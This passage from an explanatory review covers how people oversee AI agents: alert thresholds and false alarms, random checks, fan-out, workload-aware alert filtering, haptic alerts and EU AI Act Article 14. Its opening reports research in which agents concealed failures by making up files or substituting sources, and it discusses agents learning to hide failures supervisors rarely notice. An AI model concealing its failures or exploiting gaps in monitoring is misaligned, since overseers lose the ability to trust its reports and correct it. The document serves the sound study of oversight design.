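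The second step is crucial. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. These practices make the loop plausible, but they don't show that any company trains its agents on permission clicks. If a company relied mainly on automated tests, careless approvals would have less influence on the agent. Some developers are also replacing human feedback with feedback from other AI models, which could weaken the loop too, although Mitchell and colleagues worry that it would also give people less chance to correct the agent.

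It would be more troubling if an agent learned which failures people are likely to notice and hid the others. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files or replacing sources they couldn't reach with others. The research doesn't show that the agents learned to do this because their supervisors were inattentive.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a long task. That makes oversight harder, but people may still learn to do it. The third of survey respondents who had become less careful about permission requests may have been paying too little attention, or they may have learned which requests are safe. The survey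 didn't measure how often they still caught harmful requests, which would help distinguish these explanations.

Another objection is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that such agents don't exist yet and that training on the preferences of worn-out supervisors could make matters worse. Only the second point depends on the unproven feedback loop, so the first still gives a company a reason to test its supervisors now, whether or not their skills are declining.

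## Can displays, alerts or schedules direct attention better?

Better displays, alerts and advice can help a supervisor look in the right place, but each has drawbacks, and most of the evidence comes from small experiments. Arranging a screen well saves effort at little risk. Alerts can reach someone who is looking elsewhere, but when faults are rare most alerts are false, and no set of alerts covers every fault. Computer advice on what to attend to next has been less successful. In the main study, people scored no higher when they had to follow the advice than when they chose for themselves.

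### Arranging the screen

Designers can change how much a channel stands out and how much effort it takes to reach, which are two of the four terms in the SEEV model. They usually can't change the other two, how often an agent fails and how much harm a failure would do. Wickens therefore advises making important events salient and placing channels close together if people check them often or one after another. Steelman and McCarley suggest narrowing down the possible layouts with SEEV and its extension, which covers how people notice events.

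Suppose the engineer compares the database agent's log with the customer records 40 times an hour. If the records are behind another window and each switch takes five seconds, she spends 200 seconds an hour switching. With the two side by side, each comparison takes a glance of about half a second, which saves her three minutes an hour. She may benefit even more from skipping fewer comparisons, since in the access-cost experiments even a single click led people to rely on memory instead.

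Only a few channels can have the best positions, so moving one to the centre pushes another to the edge. Salience is limited in the same way, because a yellow row stands out only while most rows are another colour. A designer could reserve the strongest colour for requests to delete customer records and show routine questions in grey. But this works only for events that a program can recognise, so a plan that names the wrong table would look like any other plan.

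### Charts that match expectations

A chart can also be easy to find but slow to read. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (Kim, Chinni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confusing charts hinder people more when they are also doing another task. In the first experiment, 167 people used a legend to judge which side of a coloured map showed larger values. About half also watched messages arriving on a simulated phone and "liked" the ones about pets.

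People expect darker colours to mean larger amounts and "greater" to be at the top of a legend. Some of the legends broke one or both expectations. When lighter colours meant more, the odds of a wrong answer were about 1.7 times as high for people doing both tasks, but the difference was too small to detect for people doing only the map task. Putting "greater" at the bottom of the legend slowed correct answers by 0.12 seconds for people doing both tasks and by 0.04 seconds for people doing one.

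In the second experiment, 117 people had 1.75 seconds to judge each map. Among those given both tasks, the odds of running out of time were about a third lower when the legend met both expectations than when it broke either one.

The evidence that a second task makes confusing charts even harder to read is not strong. The key results only just reached statistical significance (p-values between 0.03 and 0.05), and the researchers had not predicted the one for response time. But following the usual conventions takes a designer almost no effort, so even a small benefit is worth having. On the engineer's spending chart, higher and darker should both mean more money.

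### Vibration as well as vision

The engineer can't read two logs at once, but she can feel a vibration while reading one. Wickens has argued that tasks interfere less when they use different senses, and two recent experiments tested touch as a way to convey information to supervisors.

In *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024), ten people watched an operator steer a cursor to follow one of three moving targets and had to say which one. The operator's joystick set the cursor's speed, so its position gave an early sign of where the cursor would go. In one condition, participants rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the operator's. In another they could only see it move, and in a third they could neither feel nor see it.

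Participants were right 88.3% of the time when they felt the joystick, 84.7% when they saw it and 86.6% with neither. Only the difference between feeling and seeing was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that touch is better than no extra information. The comparison with seeing was slightly biased towards touch, because participants had practised feeling the joystick but not watching it. But the operator steered less accurately when the joysticks were linked, which may have hidden some of the benefit of touch.

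In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles closed in. The participants used only screens, only a vest with 40 small vibrating motors, or both. Each vibration showed where a hazard was coming from.

Afterwards, people rated their own awareness of the situation. Their average score for the drone was 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. The vest also raised scores for the car, but by less, and it didn't change how demanding people found the task.

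These ratings may partly reflect confidence. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which scores on the same questionnaire matched people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. Participants also reported the number and positions of the hazards, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for those reports. The vest always indicated the hazards' positions correctly, which a real warning system could not guarantee. Because a sound announced the hazards in every condition, the experiment can't show whether a vibration would get the attention of someone busy with another task.

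A buzz on the engineer's wrist could tell her that the database agent has requested a deletion while she is reviewing code elsewhere. She would still have to read the request to judge it.

### How alerts trade misses against false alarms

A buzz, a sound or a flashing row is only as useful as the rule that triggers it. Most such rules give each event a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults and causes more false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

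pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is the proportion of events that are harmful, H is the chance that a harmful event triggers an alert, and F is the chance that a harmless one does.

Suppose the engineer's agents take 10,000 actions in a week and ten of them are harmful. An alert that catches 90% of harmful actions and goes off for only 5% of harmless ones would flag nine harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be for harmful actions. The table uses the signal detection model from the section on missed faults to show what happens when a designer moves the alert's threshold.

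| Harmless actions that trigger an alert | Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Time to check, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8 | 1,998 | 0.5% | 33 hours |
| 5% | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% | 8.5 hours |
| 1% | 7.3 | 100 | 6.8% | 1.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 10 | 30% | 14 minutes |

The engineer could easily check all the alerts at the strictest setting, but that setting misses more than half of the harmful actions. At the most sensitive setting, checking the alerts would take most of her working week.

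Narrowing what the alert covers can work better than moving the threshold. If all ten harmful actions are among 500 commands that delete or overwrite data, an alert that checks only those commands would still flag nine of them, with about 25 false alarms, so more than a quarter of the alerts would be real. However, the alert would miss any harmful action of another kind.

Security analysts, who watch computer networks for attacks, already get too many alerts. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false positives. If they chose at random which alerts to handle, they would leave about 500 real ones a day unexamined. Vectra AI sells products meant to reduce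 this problem, so it benefits from high figures. But the paper also cites research in which 85 to 99.4% of clinical alarms in hospitals were invalid.

Other studies they cite found that analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alerts that harmless local activity usually causes. This is sensible most of the time, but it fails when an attack sets off the same kind of alert, because the analyst has stopped reading them.

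### Faults that no alert covers

People who rely on alerts may also stop looking for anything else. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (Deza, Peters and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that when a computer marks likely targets in an image, people sometimes stop searching early and miss targets it didn't mark. People in the air traffic study described earlier seem to have relied on highlighting in a similar way.

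Suppose the engineer's own checks catch 30% of all faults. She then gets alerts that cover four out of five faults and catch 90% of those they cover. If she keeps checking as before, she catches about 80% of all faults. If she stops checking, she still catches 72%, far more than before the alerts. The drop from 80% to 72% is easy to overlook, but she now misses every fault the alerts don't cover, when she used to catch 30% of them.

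### Random checks

One remedy is to check some of the agents' work at random, including work that triggered no alert. If a proportion q of actions are faulty and the engineer checks n of them, the chance that her sample includes at least one faulty action is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If she checks 20 random actions a week, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one faulty action when 5% of all actions are faulty, but only a 2% chance when one in 1,000 is. Random checks are good at exposing a common fault that no alert was built to catch, such as an agent regularly misreading dates, but they would probably miss a single disastrous deletion. She can improve her chances of catching serious faults by checking riskier actions more often, such as one in ten deletions but only one in 500 edits to test files.

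Random checks also give her a fairer idea of how reliable the agents are than the failures she happens to notice. If she checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the agents' actions are faulty, provided she would have recognised a fault.

Conklin and colleagues include random checks in a design for monitoring security alerts. Their system would handle many alerts automatically, record every one it hid from the human operator, and regularly make the operator review a sample. They expect these reviews to keep operators in practice. They also say the reviews would make the automation's reliability vary, and varying reliability helped people catch failures in the flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s. The claim that reviews would vary reliability seems mistaken, because reviewing a system's work doesn't change how often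 it fails. To make reliability vary, an employer would have to plant some faults, which would also show how often the operator recognises one.

### Advice on when to stop looking

Alerts and random checks give the engineer more to look at, but Deza and colleagues built an aid that signals when people have looked long enough. In their test, 18 people searched aerial video clips for a person and judged whether that person had a weapon. The aid used an eye tracker to measure how long participants searched, how many eye movements they made and where they looked. It then estimated whether more searching would make their answer more accurate. If not, a red square labeled "Explore" turned green and its label changed to "Move On".

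The average search time fell from 2.88 to 1.94 seconds with the aid, and accuracy didn't change significantly. The size of the saving is uncertain, because the paper's statistical test gives a difference of only 0.31 seconds. People got through only about 7% more clips in 20 minutes, because searching was a small part of the about 20 seconds each clip took.

The aid also needed a lot of preparation. To measure how visible the targets were, Deza and colleagues had 13 people each complete 12 sessions of about an hour, and 11 others complete six sessions each. Nobody has comparable measurements for code, where a fault may be visible only to someone who understands what the program is for, so it would be hard to justify giving the engineer a green light as a signal to stop reading. Even for the video clips, the researchers tested the aid only with the target, a person, present half the time,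 and real targets are usually rarer.

### Advice on where to look next

Researchers have also tried to calculate which machine a supervisor should attend to next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, simulated a rescue mission in which one operator directed several robots through a building. The operator had eight minutes to collect up to 22 objects, scored a point for each one, and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end. The robots found their own way, but the operator had to choose their destinations and help them pick up objects.

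Sixteen people tried the mission with two, four, six and eight robots. Average scores were highest with four to six. Operators with eight robots could have left two idle and done as well as with six, but only three people did this. Most sent too many robots in and then ran out of time to get them out.

Crandall and colleagues used these sessions to build a computer model of the mission. It included how robots progressed with and without help, how long each interaction took, and how long operators needed to choose the next robot. They then searched about 110 billion combinations for the best order of priorities in each minute. The model predicted that operators with eight robots would score almost three points more if they followed the best combination.

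Twelve other people then tried the eight-robot mission in three ways: choosing robots themselves, choosing with the model's suggestions highlighted, or clicking "Next" and working with whichever robot the computer selected. Scores didn't differ significantly between the three, though the average was lowest when the computer chose.

Part of the reason was that people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot when the computer selected it than when they chose it themselves. They had to work out what the robot needed, whereas people who pick a robot already have some idea. The model's predictions were based on these times staying the same. They were also wrong for a more trivial reason, which was that a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive and cut the time for one part of the task from 20 seconds to 15.

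Eight of the 12 people liked the highlighted suggestions best, and eight liked the computer's selections least, although they found the work less demanding when the computer chose. People followed the suggestions only about 60% of the time, but several said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they would have missed.

Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model's predictions should "guide rather than dictate" where operators look. The suggestions didn't measurably improve scores, so they base this conclusion on people's preferences and on how easily the model went wrong. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The statistical test also treated the 36 scores as if each came from a different person, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

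A tool could suggest that the engineer check the database agent's log by highlighting it and giving a reason, such as "about to change 4,000 records". If the tool instead opened the log while she was reviewing code, she would lose her place and have to work out why the log was open.

### How many agents can one person serve?

No advice can help enough if one person simply has too many agents. *Fan-out* is the number of robots or agents that one person can keep working. A common formula for it is

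fan-out = 1 + NT / IT

where NT, the neglect time, is how long an agent can work usefully without attention, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the person spends on it each time. While she deals with one agent, the others have to manage alone, and NT/IT is how many others she can get through before the first one needs her again.

If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs the engineer for five, her fan-out is 1 + 20/5 = 5. If she needs another minute to find her place, the interaction time becomes six minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.3, so she can fully serve four agents.

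Faster agents reduce fan-out. If an agent works for 30 minutes and an engineer then needs 20 minutes to review its code, the fan-out is 2.5. If a new model does the same work in ten minutes, the fan-out falls to 1.5. The engineer can still review only three changes an hour, so extra agents only lengthen the review queue.

The formula also assumes that no two agents need help at the same time. Suppose instead that the five agents in the first example need help at random moments and for varying lengths of time, with the same averages. A standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of about six minutes each time an agent needs help. On average, about one of the five agents would be waiting at any moment, even though the engineer would be idle 20% of the time.

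A more serious limit for oversight is that fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep busy without measuring whether they are working safely. It depends on how long each agent can run before it needs attention, and the engineer may not know when that is. An agent won't ask for help if it is deleting the wrong records but hasn't detected the mistake. If she counts only the agents' own requests, that agent's neglect time will seem long, and her fan-out will look higher than it is.

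### Sending less work to a busy person

Fan-out is usually an average, but a person's capacity changes from hour to hour. Conklin and colleagues say that systems that choose which AI outputs a person should review normally consider each output's risk but not how busy the reviewer is. They propose considering both. Their example is a submarine technician who operates combat systems and, in their design, also watches security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices.

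Their system would infer the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, rather than measure it directly with a heart-rate monitor or eye tracker. For example, it would assume a high load when there is a torpedo in the water, when the submarine is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or when it has changed course or speed at least three times in an hour. The system would separately estimate how exposed the network is to attack, mainly from whether communications are active.

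For each AI analysis of an alert, the system would choose one of four responses. It could handle the alert automatically and keep a record, show the technician only the riskiest step in the analysis, ask for a full review, or send the case to experts on shore if communications allow. The system would hold back more low-value alerts when load is high and let more alerts through when exposure is high.

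Keeping workload and exposure separate is sensible, because a busy moment can also be a dangerous one. But Conklin and colleagues report no test of the system, and they call its central claim, that such data can predict how well people review alerts, a hypothesis. The rules would also give a tired beginner and a rested expert the same score. The paper includes the volume of alerts in the capacity estimate, which would let an attacker set off hundreds of trivial alerts to make the technician seem overloaded. Elsewhere the paper excludes some alert counts for this reason.

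Even a perfect estimate of a technician's workload doesn't increase how much the technician can attend to. When the technician is busiest, more alerts go unseen, and safety depends on the system having ranked them correctly.

The engineer could use a simpler version that needs no estimate of her mental state. Her tools could hold back questions that are neither urgent nor risky while she has a code review open. An agent that asks something five minutes into a 20-minute review would then sit idle for 15 minutes. That delay is often worth it for an uninterrupted review, but a request that could prevent damage should still get through.

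### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as certain tools for hiring or for running critical infrastructure, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

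Article 14 doesn't set how often an overseer must look or how many systems one person may supervise. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The engineer's coding agents are probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 may never apply to her.

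Gaube and colleagues wrote their oversight framework partly in response to such laws. They treat monitoring as signal detection and list three conditions for success: the information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. A well-placed row or a buzz helps her notice a problem, but it doesn't help if the agent's summary omits the problem, or if she reads "cleaning up duplicate records" and sees no cause for concern.

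The framework includes a template for documenting monitoring tools such as dashboards, warning systems and audit logs. An organisation uses it to record what each tool does, how it connects to the AI system, what signals it sends and how it might fail. For the engineer's spending chart, one possible failure is that the figures arrive ten minutes late. The organisation also records who is responsible for acting on the signals and whether they monitor continuously, on a schedule or only after certain events.

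Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem for the other to handle. This suggests the template can reveal gaps on paper, but the trials didn't test whether overseers then caught more errors.

They warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that guardrails set up before deployment may also be necessary. The engineer could, for instance, let the database agent delete records only in a copy of the database. A wrong deletion would then not harm customers unless she approved it, and she could review the changes when she had time.
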